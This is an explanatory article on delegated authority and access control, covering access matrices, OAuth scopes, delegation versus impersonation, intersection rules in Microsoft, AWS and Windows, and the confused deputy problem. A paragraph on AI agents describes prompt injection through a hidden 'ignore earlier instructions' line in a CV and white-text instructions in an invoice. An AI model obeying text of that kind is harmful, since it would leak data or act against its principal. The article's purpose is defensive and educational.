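# Delegated authority: limiting an agent to the rights its principal already holds

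## What are principals, permissions and delegated authority?

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data. In the simplest case, a person tries to open a file and the operating system checks whether they are allowed to. More often, people act through programs, and those programs act through other programs. For example, a backup service copies a disk overnight, a mail program opens an attachment, or an assistant built on a language model reads a contract and files it. Delegated authority is the power such a program has because somebody lets it act for them.

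A common view is that a program should be able to do only what someone has given it permission to do and what the person it serves could do anyway. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about software that uses people's online accounts for them, builds this limit into a definition. The software may use only the privileges the account holder already has, within what they have authorised, and they can withdraw the authorisation.

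Maya works in the office of a small firm and runs an assistant program that opens each incoming document, identifies it, renames it and moves it to the right folder. Maya is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the program acts and whose rights are in question. An organisation or another program can also be a principal. The assistant is her *agent*, which means any program acting for a principal, whether or not it uses AI. The documents are *resources*, as are folders, mailboxes, databases and anything else to which a system controls access. The assistant's *grant* is whatever Maya or the firm's administrator allows it to do.

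*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal more broadly, as any entity to which a system grants authorisations. By that definition, an assistant with its own account is also a principal. The narrower sense is more useful for telling two parties apart. *Subject* is a neutral word for any person or program that can hold rights.

A grant also differs from an approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grant as part of the user's authority, passed to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. Maya's standing instruction to file invoices is a grant, while her click on "yes" when the assistant proposes to delete a duplicate is an approval.

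### Permissions and the access matrix

A *permission* is a recorded right to perform one operation on one resource, and it is convenient to write it as a pair: (contract, read) is one permission and (contract, write) is another. A grant is then a set of pairs. Suppose the firm stores three files, an invoice, a contract and a list of salaries, and count renaming or moving a file as writing to it. The assistant's grant might be

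{(invoice, read), (invoice, write), (contract, read)}

This grant lets the assistant file the invoice and look at the contract, but not move the contract or do anything to the salaries.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged all the permissions in a system as a table, the *access matrix*. Each row belongs to a subject (Lampson's word was "domain"), each column to a resource, and each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the resource. With a payroll program as the third subject, the firm's matrix looks like this:

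| | Invoice | Contract | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | read, write | read, write | none |
| Filing assistant | read, write | read | none |
| Payroll program | none | read | read, write |

A real system may have thousands of subjects and millions of files, with nearly every cell empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. Lampson described two ways of splitting it up.

The first is to keep each column with its resource. The contract then has a list, called an *access control list*, with three entries: Maya may read and write, the filing assistant may read, and the payroll program may read. When a program tries to open the contract, the system checks the list for that program or the user it runs for.

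The second is to keep each row with its subject. The assistant then holds a list with one entry for reading and writing the invoice and one for reading the contract. Each entry is a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket.

The choice between access control lists and capability lists affects which questions an administrator can answer quickly. The contract's access control list shows who can open it, while the assistant's capability list shows everything it can access. Answering either question with the other kind of list means searching the whole system.

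The table's columns and rows hold the same entries, so either set of lists is enough to rebuild it, but access control lists and capabilities behave differently once rights change. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, points out that the table is a snapshot and leaves out the rules by which its entries change. The paper therefore rejects the common conclusion that the two designs are equivalent.

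### Permission and authority

The assistant may still be able to find out what people earn, even though no entry in the matrix lets it read the salary file. Suppose the payroll program, which can read the file, also accepts requests from other programs in the firm. If the assistant asks it for the manager's salary, the payroll program reads the file and sends back the figure. The assistant never opens the file, and every check along the way gives the correct result.

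The assistant here has *authority* without permission. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a system file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file for as long as Alice keeps sending copies.

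The word "authority" can mislead because Miller and Shapiro don't use it in its ordinary sense. In ordinary speech, a clerk without authority to see the salaries isn't allowed to see them. In Miller and Shapiro's sense, the assistant has that authority if it can get the figure, whether or not anybody at the firm intended it to.

Authority is also harder to work out than permission. Anyone can read a permission off the matrix, but authority depends on what the other programs do when they receive a request. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways of putting a bound on it. The cautious way assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can, and simply follows the connections: the assistant can send requests to the payroll program, the payroll program can read the salaries, so the assistant may end up with all of them. (Lampson's matrix had columns for programs as well as files, so the right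 to call another program was an entry like any other.)

The other way to bound the assistant's authority takes into account some of what the programs do. If the payroll program returns only department totals, the assistant can learn only those totals. This bound is tighter and more useful, but it is only as reliable as our knowledge of the code. A limit on an agent's permissions therefore limits its authority only to the extent that the programs it can call restrict what they do for it.

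### Access tokens and scopes

So far, one system has held all the files and programs. More often, an online storage service holds Maya's documents while the assistant runs on another company's computers, so the assistant needs a way to show the service that it has Maya's permission.

The crude way is for Maya to hand over her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most such services now follow, lists the problems with this. The other company has to store the password, typically in readable form. Its program gets far more access than it needs, and Maya cannot limit it to some of her files or to a few days. She cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them, and a break-in at any one of the companies exposes everything the password protects.

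OAuth replaces the password with an *access token*, a string of characters that a program sends with its requests and that gives it specific access for a limited time. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees the password. The server then issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The photo site checks the token and sends the photos.

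A *scope* is a label in the token that specifies which kinds of operation the token allows. The program asks for scopes, and the issuing server may grant fewer. If it does, it must report which ones it granted. Google describes one scope for Drive, its storage service, as permission to "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files". A narrower one covers "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". Google's *DriveScopes* reference page also lists a read-only scope, "See and download all your Google Drive files".

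These labels are much coarser than the pairs in the matrix. The read-only scope amounts to a pair (f, read) for every file f in Maya's Drive, including the contract and any letters from her doctor. It also covers any file she saves later, without a new decision on her part. The narrower scope, for files used with the app, is closer to what a filing assistant needs.

### Delegation and impersonation

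A valid token shows the storage service that somebody has authorised the request, but not necessarily that the assistant sent it. If the token has Maya's name on it, the service may treat the request as her own.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 addition to OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, names the two possibilities. Under *impersonation*, the agent receives the principal's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from the principal there, so the storage service treats the assistant's requests as Maya's. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify the assistant as acting for Maya.

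Their standard records this in the token. Many tokens are signed sets of labelled fields. The "sub" field names the subject, the person the token is about, and the "act" field names the actor, the party now using the rights. A delegated token for the filing assistant would have Maya in "sub" and the assistant in "act". To obtain one, a program gives the issuing server two tokens, one representing the user and one representing the acting program. If it gives only the user's token, it can get at most an impersonation token.

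*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) applies the scheme to AI agents inside companies. The company's sign-on server writes the agent's name into the token during the exchange. McGuinness notes in an April 2026 proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards provide the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

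Impersonation and delegation differ in whether others can see that an agent is acting for the principal. Either can be limited or broad. An impersonation token can be restricted to certain scopes, to a few minutes or to a single use, and a delegated token can pass on nearly all the principal's rights. But visibility still affects which limits a service can enforce. If a token names only Maya, the storage service can enforce the token's scopes but can't apply a further rule about assistants. And if the assistant deletes the contract, the service's records will show that Maya deleted it.

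This is common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online sign-in standards, reports that services often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which are secret strings that work for whoever presents them. Industry guidance in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) instead favours delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

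An agent with its own identity can also hold rights of its own, and the Coalition wants these kept distinct from the rights the agent exercises for a principal. The filing assistant, for example, might have permission to write to its own activity log, which Maya has no reason to touch. The payroll program is a clearer example because it reads the salaries using its own rights, whoever sent the request.

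### AI agents and prompt injection

Everything up to this point applies however the assistant chooses its actions. An older filing program follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as putting everything from the landlord into the folder for rent. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions while the program runs, so nobody has written down in advance which files it will open or in what order. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, mentions agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, and manage email and calendars.

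The model only produces text, and it acts by calling *tools*. South describes many of these as wrappers around services' existing interfaces, with a description of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. The filing assistant might have one tool that reads a file and another that moves it. The model reads the descriptions and writes a request, such as one to move the invoice to the March folder. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request using the assistant's token and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The storage service checks permissions when the request arrives, so the model may have a tool for moving files even though the assistant has no permission to move the contract. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do.

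Instructions and documents both reach the model as text, so the model can treat text in a document as an instruction. Text that has this effect is called *prompt injection*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Developers train models to prioritize real instructions and build detectors for injected ones, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. Maya's assistant opens documents from strangers all day. A supplier could put a sentence in white type at the foot of an invoice, asking for a copy of the contract, and the assistant would read it while filing the invoice.

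## How do a principal's own rights limit an agent's permissions?

Let P be the set of permissions the principal holds, G the grant, and E the agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can actually do once every limit applies. The basic rule for an agent acting on someone's behalf is

E = G ∩ P

The sign ∩ means intersection, so E contains only the (resource, operation) pairs that are in both G and P. Maya, in the small firm, has no rights over the salary file. If an administrator added (salaries, read) to her assistant's grant, E would stay the same, because that pair would be in G but not in P. Maya can write to the contract, but her assistant can't, because the grant includes only reading it.

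### Why both sets count

Under E = G ∩ P, whoever controls the salary file decides once whether Maya may read it, and that decision covers every program that acts for her. If the rule were E = G, she could get around the firm's refusal to show her the salaries. Her assistant's grant includes them, so she could tell it to open the file and give her the figures. Anyone who wanted to keep the salaries from her would have to check every program that takes her instructions.

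The opposite simplification, E = P, is risky because it would let the assistant do everything Maya can do. Programs have faults, some have dishonest authors, and Maya doesn't watch each action as it happens. Under the principle Saltzer and Schroeder call *least privilege*, a program should run with the smallest set of rights its job needs. For example, a filing assistant with read-only access to the contract can't damage it.

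G and P also record judgements about different things, often by different people. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a guide for programmers, describes an administrator who lets a program update every user's profile. The administrator may have good reasons to trust the program, such as its logging of each change, but trusting the program doesn't mean that anyone who runs it should be able to edit a colleague's profile. Under the rule, the administrator doesn't need to consider what each employee may see, which would be impossible when approving one program for five thousand people.

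One drawback is that the rule excludes a program that would show Maya the average salary without showing her anyone's pay, because she has no right to read the file the average comes from.

### Attenuation of privilege

The P half of the rule rests on an older principle, *attenuation of privilege*. UC Davis' *Access Control Matrix*, a set of lecture slides, gives it as "you can't increase your rights, or give rights you do not possess". A system can enforce this by rejecting any grant that exceeds the giver's rights. Or it can accept the grant as written and intersect it with the giver's rights, so that if Maya writes "all files", she still hands over only her own.

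An agent's effective permissions are the rights that are both in its grant and held by its principal. If the principal holds every right in the grant, the agent can use the whole grant. The limit removes permissions when the grant is broader than the principal's rights, or when the principal has since lost some of the granted rights.

According to the UC Davis slides, systems usually ignore the principle for the owner of a file, because an owner can easily get round it by giving herself the right, passing it on, and then deleting her own copy. P is therefore a weaker limit than it appears. Suppose Maya owns a price list and has removed her own right to edit it, to avoid accidents. The pair (price list, edit) is then not in P, so her assistant can't edit the file. But if the grant includes changing the permissions on her files, the assistant can restore Maya's right to edit and then use it.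 The assistant has then widened its own limit, even though E = G ∩ P holds throughout.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a file depends on whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may edit the list of who has access, and whether O'Hara may change who is allowed to edit that list.

The same intersection can work inside a single program. In an example from the UC Davis slides, a main program may delete both a temporary file and the file containing the operating system's core. It loads a helper procedure that may delete only the temporary file, and calls it to get the name of the file to delete. The helper returns the name of the system file. Under the scheme in the slides, calling the helper reduces the running program's rights to the intersection of its previous rights and the helper's. The program is left with only the right to delete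 the temporary file, so its attempt to delete the system file fails.

### A worked example

A *tenant*, one organisation's separate area in a shared cloud service, holds 10,000 files. Ana, who works there, can read 400 of them and edit 60 of those 400. Her set of permissions, P, pairs each operation with a file she can perform it on, so it contains 460 pairs. Her assistant's grant, "read all files", contains 10,000 pairs, one for each file.

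The intersection has 400 pairs, all for reading, so the assistant can read 400 files and edit none. The intersection excludes the other 9,600 pairs in the grant because they are not in P, and Ana's 60 editing pairs because they are not in the grant.

The table changes the grant first and then Ana's rights. Each row starts again from the original position.

| Change | Ana can read / edit | Grant | Assistant can read / edit |
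|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 / 60 | Read all files | 400 / 0 |
| Wider grant | 400 / 60 | Read and edit all files | 400 / 60 |
| Narrower grant | 400 / 60 | Read the 250 files in the finance folder | 30 / 0 |
| Ana moves to another team | 250 / 40 | Read all files | 250 / 0 |
| Ana becomes an administrator | 10,000 / 10,000 | Read all files | 10,000 / 0 |

For the finance folder row, we assume that Ana can read 30 of the folder's 250 files. The row shows that the sizes of the two sets aren't enough to work out E, because the smaller set has 250 pairs but only 30 of them are also in P.

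In the last row, the assistant can read 25 times as many files as at the start, although its grant has not changed. The grant already included the 9,600 unused pairs, and they took effect when Ana's rights grew. Giving a junior employee's assistant a broad grant therefore also means deciding what it may do in whatever job that employee has next.

### Microsoft's delegated permissions

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and calendars in Microsoft's cloud, limits an app acting on a user's behalf to what that user can already access. In Microsoft's example, an app obtains the permission Files.Read.All on behalf of a user called Tom. Despite the "All", the app can read only the files in the organisation that Tom can already access. He may have created them, a colleague may have shared them with him or his team, or he may have access through a role.

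In its guide for programmers, Microsoft calls the overlap between what the user may do and what the app may do the "effective permission". (Files.Read.All also exists as an application permission, for programs with no signed-in user, and that version does cover every file.)

The grant, G, and Tom's own rights, P, are stored in different places. The access token carries G in a field that Microsoft labels "scp", for scope. The service that stores the files records P and has to compare the two when a request arrives. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes the same division in OAuth generally, where scopes record what somebody approved and the server that holds the resource makes the access decision.

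Limiting an agent to its principal's rights protects little when both the grant and those rights are broad. Microsoft warns about a delegated permission called Directory.AccessAsUser.All, which allows nearly every operation on the organisation's directory of users, groups and devices. An agent with that grant can do close to everything the user can do in the directory, and if the user is an administrator, that covers most of it. For AI agents, Microsoft also limits the grant itself. Its system blocks some high-risk permissions for agent identities and rejects any request that includes one, regardless of who is willing to approve it.

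### AWS session policies

In AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, a *role* is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Doing so opens a *session*, and whoever opens it can attach a *session policy* to limit it. The session's permissions are the intersection of the role's and the policy's, so the policy can't add a permission that the role lacks. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a storage container, or *bucket*, called productionapp. A session policy can stop someone from deleting objects there while still letting them fetch and store objects, without the need for a second role.

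Here, P is the role's permissions and G is the session policy. This fits the rule less closely than Microsoft's does, because the upper limit belongs to the role and not to any one person. If forty employees can take on the same role, their assistants' sessions all have the same upper limit.

There is also a way around the intersection. An administrator can attach a policy to a bucket as well as to a role, and the bucket's policy can give permissions to whomever it names. Let I be the role's own permissions, S the session policy and R what the bucket's policy allows. According to AWS's current documentation, the result depends on the name in the bucket's policy. If that name is the role's, AWS adds R to the role's permissions before it opens the session, and the session policy limits the total:

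E = S ∩ (I ∪ R)

The sign ∪ means union, everything in either set. If the bucket's policy names the individual session, AWS adds R afterwards, and the session policy doesn't limit it:

E = (S ∩ I) ∪ R

Suppose the role's own permissions allow fetching and storing, the session policy allows only fetching, and the bucket's policy allows deletion. If the bucket's policy names the role, the session can only fetch. If it names the session, the session can also delete, although neither the role's own permissions nor the session policy allows deletion.

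This design can be defended because the person in charge of the bucket has named this specific session and chosen to let it delete, so the right comes from them and not through the role. But a security reviewer who reads only the role and the session policy will wrongly conclude that the session can't delete. AWS (2025) distinguishes an *implicit deny*, where a policy doesn't allow an action, from an *explicit deny*, where a statement forbids it. A direct grant to the session gets past an implicit deny, but an explicit deny overrides every permission. The session policy therefore has to forbid deletion explicitly to ensure that an assistant can't delete, because leaving deletion off the list of allowed operations isn't enough.

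### Windows restricted tokens

Windows applies a similar limit within a single computer. A Windows access token, unlike the character string used in OAuth, is a record that the operating system attaches to a running program, with identifiers for the user and the user's groups. A program can make a copy of its token that includes a list of *restricting* identifiers. According to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*, Windows then checks access twice, once with the ordinary identifiers and once with the restricting list, and both checks must allow the request.

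Say Ana belongs to the groups Staff and Finance and starts a program whose restricting list contains only Staff. A budget open only to Finance passes the first check, against her groups, but fails the second, against the restricting list. The staff handbook, open to Staff, passes both. Ana doesn't need an administrator for this, since Microsoft lets ordinary applications start other programs with a restricted version of their own token. Chromium, the open-source browser project, uses restricting identifiers this way to make Windows check everything twice.

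When a program restricts an already restricted token, Windows keeps only the identifiers that appear on both lists. This can be stricter than intersecting the permissions the two lists allow. If one list holds Staff and Finance and the other holds Staff and Auditors, only Staff remains. A request to read a report open to Finance and Auditors, but not to Staff, would pass the second check under either original list but fail it under the combined one.

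In a weaker variant, Windows checks the restricting list only when the program tries to write. The program can then read anything the user can read, so the intersection protects files from damage but not from disclosure.

Microsoft warns that a restricted program shouldn't share a desktop with unrestricted ones, because it could attack them by sending them messages. The double check limits the restricted program's own permission to open files, but not its authority, which includes what it might get an unrestricted program to do for it.

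The three systems compare as follows:

| | Microsoft delegated permissions | AWS session policies | Windows restricted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of P | The signed-in user's rights | The role's permissions | What the user's identifiers open |
| In place of G | Scopes in the token | The session policy | What the restricting identifiers open |
| Who chooses G | The user or an administrator | Whoever opens the session | The program that makes the token |
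| Who applies both limits | The service holding the data | AWS's enforcement code | The operating system |
| When | At each request | At each request | At each attempt to access an object |

### Patterns, conditions and denials

In Ana's example, the pairs could be counted, but a real system often can't list them. An AWS policy can allow "s3:Get*", which means every storage operation whose name begins with "Get", on everything in a bucket. That includes files nobody has saved yet and any matching operations Amazon adds later.

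Permissions can also depend on circumstances. In an example from the UC Davis slides, a user named Annie may paint a picture only in the early morning, so her cell in the access matrix has an entry at 3 a.m. but is empty at 10 a.m. One of AWS's sample policies allows access to a bucket of confidential data only for users who have signed in with more than one proof of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone.

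Systems therefore decide each request as it comes instead of building the set E in advance. In the current circumstances, a request belongs to E if both G and P allow it. For example, if Ana may open the payroll records only during office hours, and her assistant's grant is valid only at night, the assistant can never open the records, even though both policies cover them.

The formula is harder to apply to a permission that Ana has only after signing in with a code from her phone. If her assistant starts work at midnight, six hours after she signed in, whether she still meets that condition depends on the policy and can't be worked out from the formula.

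G and P must both allow an action, but within P one source of permission is enough. Tom can read a file if he owns it or if a colleague shared it with him. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* makes the same distinction. Within one account, policies attached to a user and policies attached to a resource combine as a union. A *permissions boundary*, which sets the maximum that a user's own policies can grant, combines with those policies as an intersection.

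AWS first checks whether any applicable policy explicitly denies the request, and refuses it if one does. It then checks the limits set for the whole organisation, the policies on the resource and on the user or role, the permissions boundary and the session policy. Apart from exceptions such as direct grants to a session, it refuses the request as soon as a required permission is missing. It also refuses any request that no policy mentions. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default in 1975, and the intersection depends on it. If the system instead allowed everything that wasn't forbidden, an administrator who forgot to mention the salary file would give every assistant access to it.

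Explicit denials also make it harder to reduce an agent's rights safely. Suppose a file's access control list allows Staff and denies Contractors, and Ana is in both groups, so she can't open the file. If she could start a program with Contractors removed from its token, the denial would no longer match, and the program could open the file. Windows avoids this by marking such a group "deny-only" instead of removing it. The group can then still be used to deny access, but not to allow it.

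### Checking at the grant and checking at each use

People change jobs, and colleagues stop sharing files with them. A system could compute the intersection once, when Ana makes the grant, and store the result. Or it could store only the grant and look up her rights at every request. Write P(t) for Ana's rights at time t, and P(0) for her rights at the moment of the grant:

- checked at the grant: E(t) = G ∩ P(0)
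- checked at each use: E(t) = G ∩ P(t)

On Monday Ana can read 400 files, and she grants her assistant "read all files", so it can read the same 400. On Tuesday she moves to the other team and can read only 250 of them. If the system checks her rights at each use, the assistant can now read only those 250 too. If the system checked her rights only on Monday, the assistant can still read all 400, and Ana can ask it for the contents of the 150 files she has just lost. The rule was meant to prevent this, which is also why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, a principle they called *complete mediation*.

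The two methods also differ when Ana gains rights. On Wednesday somebody shares 25 new files with her. With a check at each use, her assistant can read those too, 275 in all, without a new decision from her. The stored result leaves them out, which she may prefer if the new files are about a colleague's illness. A system could get both benefits with G ∩ P(0) ∩ P(t), under which the assistant loses whatever Ana loses and gains nothing until she renews the grant. In this example the assistant could read 250 files. However, Ana would get more approval requests, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

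Many real systems fall between the two. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, and its sign-in system, Entra, re-evaluates a user's access when a program asks for a new token. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond after an administrator deletes a user's account. Shorter-lived tokens would shorten this delay, but when Microsoft tried them, they made its services less reliable and didn't remove the risk.

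Its newer method, *continuous access evaluation*, has Entra notify services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint Online of events such as an account's deletion, a password change or an administrator's order to end a user's sessions. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. With this method in place, it lets tokens last up to 28 hours.

A change in group membership can take up to a day to reach the services. If Tom could read a set of files only because he belonged to a group, an app acting for him may still be able to read them for most of a day after an administrator removes him, unless the administrator also revokes his sessions. Tom may keep his own access for just as long if the service uses the same outdated record for both. The app is then still limited to what Tom can do, but both have more access than the administrator intended.

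AWS fixes the session policy when a session opens but evaluates the role's policies at each request. If an administrator removes the role's permission to delete, sessions that are already open should lose it too, provided the permission came only from the role's own policies.

Ibrahim and Li want every part of the decision to work this way for AI agents. They object that a token's contents don't change after a server issues it, so they propose keeping delegations in a live record of who may act for whom. In their example, Bob may view a folder in the engineering department's area, and he delegates for one hour to an agent with a session in that area. At each request, the system works out which agents have an active session in the folder's area and which act for somebody who may view the folder. Only agents in both sets can open it. When the hour runs out or the session leaves the area, the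 agent is no longer in both sets and loses access. It would also lose access if Bob lost his own right to view the folder and nobody else with that right had delegated to it.

A check at each use is only as current as the record it relies on. If the personnel system takes a day to report that Bob has changed departments, that record will be a day out of date.

Checking rights promptly also doesn't settle what to do about work in progress. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off may cause serious disruption. An assistant cut off halfway through reorganising 150 files would leave some in the old folders and some in the new. Losing a right also doesn't undo what the agent did with it earlier. If Ana's assistant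 summarised the 150 files on Monday and saved the summary in her own folder, both of them can still read it on Tuesday after losing access to the files, because the summary is a separate resource.

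## What makes a program a confused deputy?

A *deputy* is an agent that holds authority from more than one source. The payroll program in Maya's firm is a deputy because it reads the salaries with its own rights while handling requests from other programs. A *confused deputy* is a deputy that somebody leads into using authority from one source for a purpose that belongs to another. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

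### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare had adapted it to collect statistics on which language features people used, and it wrote these to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

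The same directory contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A user who knew that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler's licence covered the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

Hardy considers several checks that the compiler's programmer might have added, and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but nobody had thought of the name SYSX when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want the output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but that would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have to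 change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared.

The code for the debugging output was originally correct. It wrote to whatever file the user named, and the operating system refused the write if the user had no right to that file. According to Hardy, the code became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice the problem, the person adding the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file. A reviewer who reads only changed code would miss it.

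Tymshare's general rules for opening files had the same weakness. Whenever the company added a clause allowing access in a new situation, it created security problems in previously secure programs, and whenever it tightened a clause, it broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Two sources of authority

When a user ran the compiler, it received the user's rights, so it could write to the user's files. The licence gave it a second set of rights. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". Its programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name and the operation, so the compiler could not specify which rights to use. The operating system granted the request if either set of rights covered it.

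The case is easier to analyse with sets. Every request here is a request to write, so we can list files instead of (resource, operation) pairs. Let D be the deputy's own rights and P the user's:

- D = {STAT, BILL}
- P = {debug file}

The compiler may try to write statistics to STAT, debugging output to the user's debug file, or debugging output to BILL. Only the first two writes are part of its job. The table shows what happens to each write under each way of combining D and P.

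| Rule | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to the debug file | Debugging output to BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | allow | allow | refuse |
| D alone | allow | refuse | allow |
| P alone | refuse | allow | refuse |
| D ∪ P | allow | allow | allow |
| D ∩ P | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Source chosen for each write | allow, using D | allow, using P | refuse, because BILL isn't in P |

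Tymshare's system used the union of the user's rights and the compiler's own rights (D), which let the compiler do all its proper work but also destroy the billing file, BILL. Using D alone would be worse, because the compiler could still overwrite BILL but couldn't write to the user's debug file.

Limiting the compiler to P, the user's rights, protects BILL. The basic rule E = G ∩ P also gives P if running the compiler grants it everything the user can do. But users have no right to write to STAT, so the compiler couldn't write there either, and Tymshare would get no statistics.

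The intersection of D and P is empty, so the compiler can't write anything. An intersection worked well for Ana's assistant because its grant, G, defined what it could do for her, and it made sense to compare G with her rights. D contains rights that the compiler needs for Tymshare's work, and users have no reason to have them. Adding every user's files to D would let the compiler write the debugging output, but it still couldn't write to STAT, because STAT isn't in P. This change would also give the compiler a permanent right to write to every user's files.

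Moving BILL to another directory would leave STAT unprotected, and Hardy warns that STAT needs protection as well. If Tymshare moved BILL, D would contain only STAT, and the union would be {STAT, debug file}. That gives the correct result for all three writes, but a user could still name STAT as the file for the debugging output, and the union would allow it.

The system should therefore allow the compiler to write to STAT when it is recording statistics and refuse when it is writing debugging output. Both writes require the same permission, (STAT, write). A set either contains that pair or doesn't, so no set of effective permissions can give the correct result both times. The correct decision also depends on which source of authority the compiler is using.

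Gallo (2026) proves a general version of this in *Proof-of-Continuity*. A policy that depends only on the operation and the resource must treat any two requests the same way if they differ only in the events that led to them. An access matrix has the same limitation, because it has a cell for the compiler and STAT but nowhere to record why the compiler is writing. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a message to a mailing list on capabilities, Miller (2019) remarks that most formal models of access control can't express the problem. Miller suspected that this was why there seemed to be no automated tools for finding it.

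### Switching hats

Tymshare first tried to repair the system by adding a system call, a request that a program makes to the operating system. The call let a program "switch hats", as Hardy puts it, by choosing which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could select its licence, open STAT and write the statistics. It could then select the user's authority and open whatever file the user had named. If the user had named BILL or STAT, the operating system would refuse, because the user had no right to write to either file.

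This corresponds to the last row of the table, and it worked for the compiler. But Tymshare soon found that some of its applications needed more than two authorities. For example, a program might take records from one customer, combine them with another customer's and log the job in a file of its own. It would then act with three sets of rights, and choosing between the program's own authority and its caller's on each call wouldn't distinguish the two customers.

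Separate mechanisms also gave programs authority over things other than files, and Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to extend the call to cover them. The changes also affected more than one part of the system.

Hat switching also relies on programmers to use it correctly. If the compiler selects its licence to open STAT and the programmer has forgotten to make it switch back, it will open the next file under the same licence, and a user who names BILL can overwrite it again.

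Hardy saw it as another sign of bad design that the system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to give it the right to do so. The compiler got the name BILL from the user and the right to write to BILL from the licence. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which combine the name and the right.

### Formal definitions

A useful definition of a confused deputy has to treat the compiler's write to BILL as a fault and its ordinary write to STAT as legitimate. This is hard because in both cases a user starts the compiler, and the compiler then writes to a file that the user has no right to write to.

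Interest in definitions has grown with AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), for example, applies Hardy's diagnosis to agents that hold an operator's credentials while acting for users. Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity*, which also has such agents in view, begins with a definition that has four conditions:

1. The user doesn't have a certain permission.
2. The deputy does have it.
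3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence, the deputy performs the operation.

The write to BILL meets all four conditions. So does the ordinary write to STAT, since the user can't write to STAT but the compiler can, and it does so because the user ran it. Read literally, the definition makes the compiler a confused deputy every time it records statistics, even when the user asks for no debugging output.

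Later in the paper, Gallo narrows the definition. The user's request must also designate the target, and the user must not have been entitled to cause the action. An ordinary request to compile a program doesn't designate STAT, so writing the statistics counts as the compiler's own housekeeping. If the user names STAT as the debug file, the request designates it, and the write is a fault.

A payment service moves money between banks, which its customers have no right to do directly. But a customer is entitled to cause a payment, so under the condition about entitlement, the service isn't a confused deputy when it makes one.

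The narrower definition gives the correct result for all the compiler's writes, but somebody still has to decide which actions are housekeeping. Gallo acknowledges that a program under an attacker's influence could treat an action caused by a request as its own housekeeping, and leaves the problem to future work. In the sequel, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (September 2026), Gallo says that Hardy's compiler did this when it wrote to BILL.

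The sequel also has a new definition, which doesn't mention designation. A deputy is confused if a request causes an effect outside the authority the request started with, and the deputy's right to produce that effect comes from another source. Gallo proves that this can't happen if the system checks every effect against the actual resource and traces every effect to the request that caused it.

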